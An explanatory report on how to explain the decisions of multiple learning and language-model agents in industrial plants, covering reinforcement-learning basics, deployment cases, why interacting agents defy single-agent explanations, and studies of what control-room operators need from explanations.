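# Explaining the decisions of multiple AI agents in industrial plants

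## Industrial agents and what it means to explain them

Explaining the decisions of multiple AI agents in industrial plants means giving operators, engineers and investigators an accurate account of why several pieces of software acting on the same physical process did what they did. An agent here is software that observes a situation and chooses actions towards a goal. A plant is the physical installation it acts on, such as a paper mill, a compressor station or a warehouse. Agents in a plant can affect one another without exchanging messages. For example, when one agent opens a valve, the pressure changes at a sensor that another agent reads.

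The subject combines reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to make sequences of decisions, with explainable AI, which looks for ways to make opaque models understandable. Several of the best-known methods in explainable AI began as tools for explaining single classifiers.

### The layers of a plant

Engineers commonly describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, a stack of levels that runs from sensors and valves up to business systems. Levels 0 to 3 hold operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Levels 4 and 5 hold ordinary corporate IT. The table follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies.

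| Level | Typical equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that spot local anomalies, balance loads or help hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Distributed control systems, SCADA systems, operators' screens | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
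| 3: site-wide supervisory | Manufacturing execution systems, historians (databases of past process readings) | Predicting maintenance needs, recommending actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business | IT systems for business processes | Agents and language models that improve workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data |

Different people work at each level, though the division varies by plant. Instrument technicians and electricians maintain the field devices, and control engineers program the PLCs. Control-room operators work in shifts at level 2, where they monitor the process and intervene when it deviates from normal operation. Process engineers, production planners and maintenance planners rely mostly on level 3, and managers and IT staff rely mostly on the levels above.

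In CISA's examples, AI used near the process mostly makes predictions and issues warnings, and agents and language models are named only at the top of the plant hierarchy. In a few plants, learned agents at the supervisory level go further and set valves or heating units themselves.

### Three kinds of agent

*A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (Bahrpeyma and Reichelt, 2026) points out that applied papers use the word "agent" for structurally different things, from a trained control policy to a role that a chatbot plays in a team of chatbots. Three kinds of agent are worth distinguishing for industrial purposes.

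Learned controllers set physical quantities such as valve positions, temperatures or loads, often every few seconds or minutes. At an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, one controller adjusts two valves on a distillation column for butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to set both valves by hand because the plant's conventional control could not hold the liquid level steady, according to *"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study by Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the controller.

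Scheduling and logistics agents decide which machine does each job, in what order, and which vehicle fetches it. *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026) is an example from mobile robotics. *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (2025) describes a factory for elevator door headers, where a learned scheduler assigned workpieces to two parallel lines and ordered the robot operations in an assembly cell.

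Language-model agents use a large language model to plan, call software tools and exchange messages. Unlike the other two kinds, they can read maintenance logs and talk to staff, and they usually investigate a fault and recommend a response. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) compares these systems with an earlier review of conventional industrial agents. Evidence of interaction with humans was 37 percentage points more common in the newer systems, and evidence of negotiation between agents was 39 points less common. The two samples were chosen in different ways, so these differences are only descriptive. Still, they suggest that many systems presented as teams of agents do little of the negotiating over machines and jobs that older industrial agents did through fixed protocols.

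Bahrpeyma and Reichelt judge from the evidence so far that learned numeric policies are better suited to frequent, structured coordination, and language models to slower work such as supervisory planning and interpreting instructions.

### How a learning agent chooses

The rest of this report uses the terms state, action, reward and policy. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) provides a small example, a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt. The network has two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to make heat and electricity, plus a boiler and a storage tank that the agent can charge or discharge.

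- The **state** is the information that bears on the decision: storage temperatures, heat demand, which devices are running and for how long, electricity demand elsewhere in the factory, and energy prices.
- The **action** is a choice of one of three settings for each of the four devices, which the agent makes every 180 seconds. That gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations, less those that would stop a heat and power unit before it has run for three hours.
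- The **reward** is a number that scores each step. Here it combines the cost of electricity, gas and maintenance with weighted penalties for such things as missed temperatures and frequent switching.
- The **policy**, written π(a | s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action *a* in each state *s*. In current systems it is often a neural network.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually in the discounted form

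J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The choice of γ matters more than it looks. With γ = 0.99 and a step of three minutes, a reward one hour away keeps about 82% of its weight and a reward one day away less than 1%, so an agent trained that way has almost no reason to store heat for tomorrow's high electricity price. (The value is an illustration, not the Darmstadt setting.)

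The agent also works within an older control system. In Darmstadt, the PLC still handles pumps, valves and low-level temperature control, and it switches back to the old rule-based controller whenever the buffer storage leaves its permitted temperature range. Explaining an hour of unusual behavior in that plant therefore requires first establishing which controller was in charge.

The agent also does not see the whole state. For example, three sensors in a storage tank are not enough to determine exactly how much heat it holds. Researchers call this partial observability, and they call the information the agent does receive an observation.

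Now suppose each of the four devices had its own agent. *AI for the Operation of Critical Infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard mathematical model for this case, the Markov game. Each agent *i* picks its own action aᵢ, but the probability of the next state, P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), and each agent's reward depend on all the agents' actions. The total reward one agent can get therefore depends on the other agents' policies. If the agents share a goal and each receives only local observations, the problem becomes a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents by trial and error in a shared environment.

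A common approach to MARL is centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use global information, including what every agent observed and did. In operation, each agent acts on its own observation oᵢ through its own policy πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ). The boiler's agent might learn to keep the boiler off on cold mornings because the heat and power units always started then during training, and continue to do so in a plant where it gets no readings from those units.

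*Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025) uses a simulated benchmark with one agent for a sorting machine and another for the presses behind it. The agents have separate rewards and learn one after the other, so one agent's behavior has already settled when the other adapts to it.

### What counts as an explanation

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and sorted them by whether they try to explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of events, or a single action in a given situation. These categories relate to the difference between explaining a model and explaining a behaviour, which matters a good deal in a plant. Explaining a model means showing how its inputs lead to its output, while explaining a behaviour means accounting for what the agent does over time in its surroundings, which can require facts from outside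 the model.

The Darmstadt agent kept the storage tank permanently active, switched often between charging and discharging, and never used the second heat and power unit. A perfect readout of the network's calculations would show which inputs triggered each switch. Lademann and colleagues instead attributed the pattern mainly to three choices that people made before the agent first acted in the plant: the lack of forecasts among the inputs, the weights in the reward, and a discount factor that gave too little weight to future rewards.

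An interpretable model is one a person can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training, for a model that people can't read directly. One common form is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. An interpretable model avoids the risk that the explanation doesn't match the model, but a rule list long enough to run a plant may be no easier to follow than a neural network.

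Transparency and explainability overlap, and writers do not use the words consistently. In the wider sense, a system is transparent if people can inspect its code, training data, logs and current mode. It is explainable if they can get an understandable answer when they ask why it did something. A neural network is highly transparent to an engineer who has all its weights, but it may not be explainable at all. Saulières uses "transparent" more narrowly, for behaviour that a method makes readable by design.

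Three further terms need definitions.

**Fidelity** is how closely an explanation matches what the agent computes and does. For a surrogate, one simple measure is how often it picks the same action as the original agent. A surrogate with 95% agreement would still differ from the Darmstadt agent on about 24 of its 480 daily decisions, and the average does not show whether those 24 fall in quiet hours or in the hour somebody needs to investigate.

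**Feature attribution** scores how much each input contributed to an output. For a decision to start the boiler, it might give most of the weight to the temperature at the top of the buffer tank and very little to the gas price.

A **counterfactual explanation** identifies what would have had to be different for the agent to decide differently. For example, the boiler would have stayed off if the temperature had been three degrees higher. Engineers also ask counterfactual questions about outcomes, such as whether the tank would still have run cold. Answering these questions requires a simulation of the process as well as the policy, because the plant and the other agents would have responded to the change.

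### How far deployment has gone

Trade coverage in 2026 tends to describe industrial agents as coordinators and advisers. One such article, published undated by TechTarget, cites a 2026 qualitative study of industrial adoption without naming it. The description closely fits *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), which reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. The most advanced use in production was an AI assistant at seven of the companies, an agent with a bounded task at four, and a set of cooperating agents at one. But the interviews were about software development, including code review, documentation and testing, so they are at best indirect evidence about who or what controls a plant.

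Henkel and colleagues come closer to the question. They screened 2,341 publications on industrial agents built around language models and similar models, and kept 88. Three quarters of these described systems at technology readiness levels 4 to 6 on the usual nine-level scale, which range from laboratory validation to demonstration in a realistic environment. Only eight (9.1%) offered deployment-oriented evidence. The agents' most common purposes were assisting users, monitoring and process optimisation.

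Some researchers let language-model agents run production in simulation. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) reports results for nine production challenges, each run ten times. The reported means cover only successful runs, so they don't measure the consequences of a failed run.

On 21 October 2026, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced agents that will "recommend or initiate corrective actions" while plant staff keep making the critical decisions, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing. The companies are building on a monitoring system that a Chilean paper producer has used for three years, but the agents themselves have no track record yet.

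Learned controllers have been used in real plants for longer, but in few cases. At first, operators at ENEOS Materials typed the controller's proposed valve settings into the control system themselves. The controller then ran the column directly for 35 days in early 2022, and for most of the following year after a maintenance shutdown. The company formally adopted it in March 2023, which Yokogawa (2023) called the first such adoption in the world for direct control of a plant. Yokogawa reports that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control, but no independent evaluation accompanies the figure. During the 35 days, several operators telephoned a colleague to ask whether they could switch the AI off, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. This case involves only one learning agent, which controls two valves.

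Independent researchers found a weaker result in Darmstadt. In a 90-day simulation, their agent's operating costs were 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.8 for the rule-based controller. In a three-day test on the real network, the agent cost slightly more than the rule-based controller (8.6 cents against 8.3), and its average shortfall from the target temperature was 3.5 degrees, compared with 1.1. It did better only on carbon dioxide emissions, and only slightly. The test was short, and the starting conditions differed between the two runs. But the other studies of industrial energy systems that Lademann and colleagues list rely almost entirely on simulation, so there are few real-world results to compare it with. The door-header scheduler did run in a commercial factory, on a pilot order of five workpieces.

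Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia is the best public candidate for a working plant with several interacting learning agents. Yokogawa (2025) announced that multiple coordinated reinforcement-learning agents directly control acid gas removal there, after being trained on a simulator and introduced in three phases. The company reported initial reductions of 10% to 15% in the use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gas), and about 5% in power use, with a detailed evaluation still under way. The announcement leaves out how the agents divide the unit between them, what each one observes and whether they trained together. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell how much the agents respond to one another or what an explanation of their joint behaviour would have to cover.

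## Why several interacting agents are harder to explain than one model

Even if Aramco published the complete policy of every agent at Fadhili, a reader could explain each agent's choices and still not know why the unit as a whole behaved as it did. Woodgate, Collins and colleagues point out in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems* that a multi-agent system's behaviour comes from the interactions between agents, and that examining the agents individually does not always reveal it.

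### Two compressors and one shortage

In an invented example, two compressors feed one tank of compressed air. The factory's machines draw 10 units of air a minute and the compressors supply 7, so the tank pressure falls. Each compressor has its own learned agent, which reads the tank pressure and can raise its compressor's output by 3 units. Both agents receive the same low reading and each add 3 units, so the supply rises to 13 units a minute, which is 3 more than the machines draw.

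A feature attribution for either agent A's or agent B's decision would give nearly all the weight to the low pressure. Both attributions would correctly describe what the networks compute, but they wouldn't explain why the plant got 6 more units when it needed only 3. The surplus arose because nothing determined which compressor should respond, so both did. A message between the agents or different switching pressures for the two compressors would have determined this.

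Counterfactual explanations run into a different difficulty. If A had done nothing, the supply would have been 10, exactly what the factory needed. If B had done nothing, it would also have been 10. An engineer who tests the agents one at a time therefore finds that each action was unnecessary and that each one caused the surplus. Yet if neither agent had acted, the shortage would have continued. (How to divide responsibility in such cases is a problem in itself.)

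*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) separates explaining an agent's behaviour from explaining the outcomes of that behaviour. "Pressure was low" explains both agents' behaviour. The surplus is an outcome, and it doesn't follow from either agent's behaviour alone.

If the agents react to high pressure in the same way in the next minute, each cuts 3 units, the supply drops back to 7 and the cycle starts again. An operator would see the pressure swing up and down, while each agent's log would show only sensible reactions. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as system behaviour that nobody can deduce or explain from the behaviour of the single components. The swings fit that definition if one has only A's policy or only B's. Somebody with both policies and a model of the tank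 could predict them easily, so the swings can be explained, but the explanation has to cover both agents and the tank together.

### When another agent changes

An explanation often says what an action was expected to achieve. With several agents, that depends on what the others do. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the dependence as a formula, given here in the notation used above for the Markov game:

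Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

As before, s is the current state, s′ is a possible next state and aᵢ is the action of agent *i*. P is still the probability of the next state given everyone's actions, which depends on the physics and the equipment. The other symbols are new:

- **a₋ᵢ** is the combination of actions that all the other agents choose.
- **π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s)** is the probability that the other agents choose that combination in state s. If they choose independently, it is the product of their individual policies.
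- **Σ** adds up the results for every combination the others could choose.
- **Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ)** is the probability of reaching s′ as agent *i* experiences it, when it takes action aᵢ.

Suppose that when the pressure is low, B adds 3 units with probability 0.1 and otherwise does nothing. If A adds 3, the supply rises to 10 with probability 0.9 and to 13 with probability 0.1. Engineers then retrain B to respond more readily to shortages, and it now adds 3 with probability 0.8. The same action by A therefore produces a supply of 13 with probability 0.8. A's network and the compressors are unchanged, so π₋ᵢ is the only term on the right-hand side that has changed.

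Retraining B doesn't change what A's network computes for a given pressure reading, so a feature attribution for that reading is still correct. But the explanation "A adds 3 units because that usually restores the balance" no longer holds, because adding 3 units restored the balance nine times in ten before the retraining and does so only twice in ten after it. Researchers call this non-stationarity, meaning that the situation an agent faces changes over time, here because another agent has a new policy. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent's expected total reward can change for the same reason, even when its own policy and the environment stay fixed.

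A plant can keep its agents from changing for a while by freezing their policies. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that, from any one agent's point of view, other agents with fixed policies are part of a stationary environment. Explanations can then become obsolete at each update rather than from minute to minute, but someone still has to identify which ones are out of date.

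Freezing doesn't remove the effects of training, though. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes an agent's optimal policy as a best response to the policies of the others. The boiler agent that learned to stay off on cold mornings, for example, may have done so in response to policies that no longer exist. Engineers also can't treat the other agents' changes during training as random noise and average them out, because the changes come from structured learning, as the survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses.

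*Decomposition of Industrial Systems for Energy Efficiency Optimization with OptTopo* (2022) describes work with Siemens in which several machines' agents learned to lower their joint energy consumption. Because the agents influenced one another, the developers could no longer assume the Markov condition, that the current state and action are enough to predict what happens next. Explaining where non-stationarity comes from is still largely an aim, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) lists it among the explanations that would give valuable insight into multi-agent systems.

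### No agent has the whole reason

The surplus in the compressor example happened partly because neither agent had information that the other was about to respond. Feature attribution can't score a reading the agent never got, so both agents' lists omit the most important item.

An agent's current inputs may not be enough to explain its decision either. According to Lin and colleagues, policies in practice often depend on past observations because agents use them to infer parts of the state that their sensors miss and to estimate what the other agents will do. These estimates can become circular, since each agent's choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

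*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) tested the simple approach of merging single-agent explanations. The simulated robots observed only nearby squares of a grid and had no shared clock, so their records often didn't show which of two tasks came first. In a warehouse with 4 robots and 19 tasks, the merged explanations of when robots complete a task contained 267 conditions, all presented as certain because merging ignored the question of order. A method that kept track of the unknown order produced 153 conditions and marked them all as only possible.

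When an operator asks why the pressure is swinging, somebody or something also has to answer. Woodgate and colleagues list who should provide the explanation as an open question for multi-agent systems. In the compressor plant, neither agent could explain the swings, however well it reported its own reasons.

### Effects that appear elsewhere and later

When agents affect each other through the plant, the effect often shows up in a different unit from the cause. *Comparing Approaches to Distributed Control of Fluid Systems based on Multi-Agent Systems* (Logan, Stürmer and colleagues, 2022) describes the conventional arrangement for pumped systems, in which the pumps maintain a pressure difference and each valve has its own local controller. These controllers don't account for the coupling between them. When one valve opens, the pressure at the others tends to drop, and their controllers open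 them further to compensate. Explaining one of these later movements by the falling flow at that valve would be correct, but would leave out the valve that opened first.

Rewards can also make it harder to tell what caused an effect. *PowerGridworld* (2021), a simulation package for power systems, includes an example with three buildings, each with an agent that controls air conditioning, solar panels and a battery. The buildings share a voltage limit, and when the voltage leaves the permitted range, each agent receives a third of the penalty, regardless of whose load caused it. If one agent learned to charge its battery less at noon, the reason might be a neighbouring building's behaviour during training.

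Delay adds to the confusion. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, model the pressure in a compressed-air tank with a simple equation:

p(t + Δt) = p(t) + ΔV · p(t) / V

Here p is the pressure, V is the volume of the tank, and ΔV is the air that all the compressors supplied during the time step minus the air that the factory used. If V is 60 and the surplus is 3 units a minute, the pressure rises by 5% a minute. If the compressors in the invented example stay at 13 units, the pressure takes about three minutes to go from 5% below normal to 10% above normal, where an alarm might sound. By then the operator's screen shows high pressure and two agents that have not changed anything for three minutes. The pressure reading doesn't help identify the cause, because ΔV depends on the compressors'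 total output, not on each one's share.

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain in systems of language-model agents, using a hypothetical example. An error of perception at step *t* constrains the reasoning at *t*+2, influences the choice of a tool at *t*+4 and leads to a failed action at *t*+7. Even a perfectly accurate explanation of the action at *t*+7 would not lead an investigator back to the original error. Explanations of all the steps are also difficult to combine, because they come in forms that can't be added together, such as highlighted parts of an image, weights on words and logs of software calls.

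### The number of combinations

Nine agents with five possible actions each have 5⁹ = 1,953,125 joint actions in every state. An engineer who asks why one agent did not act differently has 4 alternatives to consider, but there are 1,953,124 for the nine agents together. Varying one agent at a time cuts the number to 36, but the compressor example shows that this isn't enough. Varying two at a time adds 576. The relevant number is probably much smaller in most plants, because many units interact strongly with only a few neighbours, but someone has to know which neighbours those are.

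Summaries of behaviour also grow quickly. Boggess and colleagues compared their own method, which produces a joint summary for all the robots, with an adapted single-agent method that draws a separate graph of task sequences for each robot and places the graphs side by side. With nine robots and seven tasks, the separate graphs had 534 nodes in total, while a joint summary had 8. This overstates the advantage of the joint summary, because the 534 nodes cover 100 runs and the 8 cover only one, and each of the 100 runs in this test had a different joint summary. Twenty participants, recruited through university mailing lists, correctly answered an average of 3.1 of 6 questions with the separate graphs and 4.25 with joint summaries.

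Boggess and colleagues also warn that separate graphs can mislead, because each robot's most likely behaviour need not be part of the group's most likely behaviour. Suppose two warehouse vehicles follow one of three patterns:

| Share of runs | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Aisle 1 | Aisle 2 |
| 30% | Aisle 1 | Aisle 3 |
| 40% | Aisle 2 | Aisle 1 |

Aisle 1 is the most common choice for both vehicle A (60% of runs) and vehicle B (40%), but they never take it in the same run. Two summaries that each accurately give one vehicle's most common choice would therefore wrongly show both vehicles in aisle 1.

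### Signals that people cannot read

Some agents exchange messages that nobody designed. Typically, each agent outputs a short list of numbers along with its action, and the other agents receive the list as an extra input. Training adjusts senders and receivers together to increase the reward, but nothing in it pushes the numbers towards meanings that a person would recognise.

Suppose agent A sends agent B the number 0.7, and B then leaves its compressor's settings unchanged. A feature attribution might give the message 80% of the weight in B's decision, which is accurate but of little use to an operator who doesn't know what 0.7 means. An engineer might find in the logs that A usually raises its output after sending 0.7. But A also sends it when the pressure is low, so it could mean either that A will raise its output or that the pressure is low. Replacing 0.7 with another number in a simulator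 would show whether the message affects B in that situation, but not what it does on a night shift with one compressor out of service. The next round of training could also change what 0.7 means.

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider learned messages harder to interpret than natural language. They think decoding might involve finding patterns, or comparing the agents' internal representations to identify similar messages. They also suggest experiments that alter messages, such as replacing 0.7. These are proposals for research rather than tested methods. Poupart and colleagues count parameter sharing, where several agents use the same network weights, as a kind of communication too, although it leaves no message to log.

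Language-model agents write to each other in words that people can read. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is not enough to explain the agents' decisions, because no interpretability tools show which message an agent misunderstood or whether the agents share the same context.

Lin and colleagues try to avoid unreadable policies by having a language model write each agent's policy as program code. People can read this code, and the language model uses it when adapting another agent's policy. The researchers tested the method on small coordination games and a simulated food-gathering task, both much simpler than a plant.

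### Would a central controller solve the problem?

One way to avoid the difficulty of explaining several agents is to use a single agent. Bezold and colleagues used a single learned policy to control several compressors in a compressed-air system. They explained its decisions by testing it on hand-made situations, measuring how strongly small changes in each input affected its output, and applying SHAP, a feature-attribution method. Tank pressure and the demand forecast dominated the decisions, and readings from individual compressors mattered less. In simulation, the policy used about 4% less energy than the controller installed at the real site.

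Central control removes several of the difficulties. In the invented plant, one controller would add 3 units in total, and "pressure was low" would be much closer to a full explanation. No other learning agent could change the consequences of its actions, and the compressors would need no private signals. But the process would still have delays, and the number of combinations would stay the same, because one controller for nine devices with five settings each also has 1,953,125 joint actions. The controller also cannot control everything in the plant. If another agent schedules the machines that use the air, the two agents affect each other just as the compressors did.

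According to Logan and colleagues, central control is not very popular for pumps and valves because it needs all the measurements and settings in one place, plus a model of the system that engineers have to build and maintain. This is often not worth the effort because fluid systems differ so much from one another. Logan and colleagues also hypothesized that communication failures would harm central control more than distributed control. When they compared the two on a generic fluid system, the distributed agents were about as energy efficient as centralized optimal control. A plant that can save nearly as much energy without a central model has a good reason to accept several agents, even if they are harder to explain.

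Sharing more information between separate agents doesn't always help. Logan and colleagues found that excessive sharing was a disadvantage because it made the agents' information too interdependent. Woodgate and colleagues cite traffic research in which telling every queuing driver about an extra road can lengthen the delay for everyone. Similarly, if both compressor agents knew that the shortage was exactly 3 units, both might still add 3.

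In a hierarchy, a supervising agent might order A to add 3 units and B to do nothing. The system records the order, so investigators can see which agent was supposed to respond and check whether the order was wrong or an agent didn't follow it. The record doesn't include the reason for the order. Zhu and colleagues list questions that remain in layered systems of language-model agents, such as which agent broke the goal into tasks and why it later changed the plan. Between orders, the lower agents still act on their own observations and affect each other through the process.

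Hierarchies may also reduce performance. Rodriguez (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, compared ways of organising language-model agents that schedule meeting rooms. In the emergent version, the agents had no roles and sent no messages. Each looked for problems in part of a shared schedule and proposed changes to reduce them. In 270 trials of each approach, this version solved 48.5% of the scheduling problems, compared with 11.1% for agents that conversed and 1.5% for a hierarchy. Rodriguez concedes that the emergent version is less transparent, because its agents react without explaining their reasoning.

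The result is weak evidence against hierarchies in plants. The hierarchy solved about four problems and a random method solved about one (0.4%), which suggests that this particular hierarchy was poor. The emergent version also depends on problems in which fixing one part rarely disturbs a distant part, and a shared tank or pipe makes such disturbances common. Rodriguez's program also compares competing proposals, applies the best one and rejects any that would make the schedule worse. The compressors have no such step, because the air from both is in the tank before anyone can compare the two responses, so somebody has to decide in advance which agent responds.

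## What operators need, and how needs become requirements

An operator has to supervise the result, whichever compressor responds. Research on what operators want explained is recent and comes from few places. It began with predictions in *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, 2021), written by a team mostly from ABB, a large supplier of industrial automation. (XAI means explainable AI.) The team drew on its experience of industrial projects and had no study participants. It called its five main claims theses because nobody had yet tested them.

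They expected operators to switch off AI that came without explanations, as some had done with model-predictive control, an older technique that calculates control moves from a model of the process. They thought operators would care more about individual predictions than about the whole model, and would often have little time. How long a person takes to understand an explanation therefore matters, but they knew of only one publication that had measured this. They also wanted explanations to adapt to the user's situation, and experts to be able to correct the AI. They assumed that machine learning would mostly advise people, who would still make the decisions, but the controllers at ENEOS Materials and Fadhili don't fit that assumption.

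Much of the later fieldwork was part of EXPLAIN, a publicly funded project that ran from May 2022 to April 2025 with 15 partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Its guidebook for practitioners, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, collects the project's lessons.

### How operators already look for causes

For *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues interviewed and observed ten control-room operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants in 2022 and 2023, for an hour each during their shifts. These plants cook wood chips in a digester to remove lignin, the substance that binds the fibres. The Kappa number measures how much lignin remains, and a typical target is 30.

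When Kappa becomes unstable, the operators want to know whether it will stay within the permitted range and, if not, what to change. They plot several related variables in one chart and look back up to eight hours for a deviation that could be the cause. If they don't find one, they search for a similar situation weeks, months or even a year earlier and look at what worked then.

Before they worked with AI, the operators already explained the process in terms of causes and past cases. They read the AI's explanations the same way, which caused some of the misunderstandings in the next study.

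### Why a ranking of sensors was not enough

*Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024) reports an on-site test of a forecasting dashboard with eight operators in copper mining and six in pulp making. In the copper case, a neural network forecast the results of flotation, which separates copper minerals from ground ore. In the pulp case, it forecast Kappa. The dashboard ranked the sensors by feature importance, a kind of feature attribution, and showed how accurate past forecasts had been. The operators tried to predict the model's output, rated and compared the explanations, and gave interviews. The findings below come from those interviews.

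Most operators did not understand the ranking at first glance. Those who knew less about AI commonly took an important sensor to be a cause of the forecast change, and were puzzled that Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa. A statistical model can be expected to rely on the current value of Kappa because it is a good guide to the next one, but Kappa makes no sense as a cause of its own change. Operators also could not see why the flotation model used the day of the month as an input. Some mistook the bands that showed past accuracy for the range the process should stay in.

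The model could only forecast, but most participants also thought that it adjusted the important features by itself to improve the results, and a few believed it could change the process directly, for example by dosing chemicals. The researchers suggest that operators were drawing on their experience of the plant's existing automatic controls, which do change the process.

The ranking was useful because it led operators to check the highly ranked sensors first, but Zhang and colleagues concluded that feature importance alone was not sufficient. For safety reasons, they ran the test on a separate system in a separate room, so it doesn't show how operators would use the dashboard during a real disturbance.

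Feature importance did better in a different task. The EXPLAIN Project reports that operators at a German power plant rated it the most helpful part of a dashboard for detecting anomalies, because it would help a colleague in the field find the faulty equipment. The two results are compatible because operators in the forecasting study were asking about causes, and a ranking of sensors can help locate a problem even if it can't identify the cause.

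### Past cases and what-if questions

Zhang and colleagues built their counterfactual interface around the habits they had observed in the ten operators. The user sets a target range for Kappa, which was 27 to 32 in the test. The program searches the historical data for periods when conditions were close to the present ones and Kappa stayed within that range, and displays five. A bar chart shows feature importance for the present forecast and for a selected past case, and the operator can plot sensor readings from both periods together.

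Five operators from one pulp and paper manufacturer tried the prototype in February 2024. Four chose past cases combined with feature importance as most helpful for understanding why the model made its predictions. Three chose past cases alone as most helpful for deciding what to adjust. In practice, some relied mainly on comparing current readings with past cases. Several were dissatisfied when a past case did not match current readings closely. Participants also wanted to know more about each case, such as its date, whether a value came from a sensor or the laboratory, and what outside factors had affected it.

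These preferences are weak evidence, because the sample was tiny and the prototype showed some sensors under the wrong names. The past cases also aren't strict counterfactuals, because they show that Kappa was acceptable under other conditions, but not the smallest change that would make it acceptable now. If the wood was drier on the earlier date, copying that day's settings might not work.

Operators in another study wanted to test changes before making them. In *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025) used participatory design, in which future users help create the product. They interviewed five operators in the control room of a paper mill, held three workshops with two operators each, and had three operators who were new to the project evaluate the result.

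The interviewees wanted brief, direct exchanges with the AI, and one suggested that it respond to disagreement with a question or an alternative. In the workshops, operators doubted that they would keep rating the model's predictions, because this would help only the AI. They preferred a forecast graph where they could add a planned adjustment and see the forecast change. "Today we guess a lot," said one evaluator, who thought the graph would let operators test their ideas.

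The evaluators used an interactive mock-up, so the study shows that they want to ask what-if questions but does not test whether a model would answer them correctly. The model behind the design forecasts 90 minutes ahead, but adjustments to the digester typically take several hours to have an effect, so the graph could miss much of the effect the operator wants to see. A model trained on past records may also have learned what usually accompanies an adjustment rather than what the adjustment causes.

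The three studies of flotation and pulp agree on several points, but they are not independent. Emmanuel Brorsson, an ABB researcher, co-wrote all of them, and each includes the digester.

### Different jobs, different questions

In *Assessing Model Requirements for Explainable AI* (2023), Heider, Stegherr and colleagues compared roles at REHAU, a manufacturer that planned an agent to suggest machine settings to operators. Their example was an extruder, which melts plastic and presses it into shape, and which has eight adjustable parameters that affect the pressure. After a pilot interview with the director responsible for factory automation, they interviewed four employees for about 45 minutes each: a process engineer, a head of plant optimization and two members of the data department.

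According to these interviews, operators want explanations of two or three sentences, and only when they ask for them. Process engineers want to inspect the whole model, and especially the decisions that went wrong. Production managers want to know why errors occur and how well the system performs overall.

The table combines these answers with the other sources. "Time" means how long the person can usually spend on the explanation.

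| Role | Typical question | Time | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Will the process stay in range, and what should I do if it won't? | Very little during a disturbance, more in steady operation | A few sentences about the present situation, with trends and past cases available |
| Maintenance technician | Which machine is deteriorating, and when must we repair it? | Often enough to plan the work, little after a breakdown | The location, the abnormal signal and a comparison with normal readings |
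| Process engineer | Why did the agent choose badly, and does the model fit what we know about the process? | Hours or days | The whole model, its training data and individual decisions |
| Safety engineer | Could the agents cause a hazard, and which protection would stop it? | Long before approval, less after an incident | Limits, failure cases and a complete sequence of events |
| Manager | Is the system performing well, and who is responsible when it isn't? | Short, regular reviews | Totals, trends and the main reasons for poor results |

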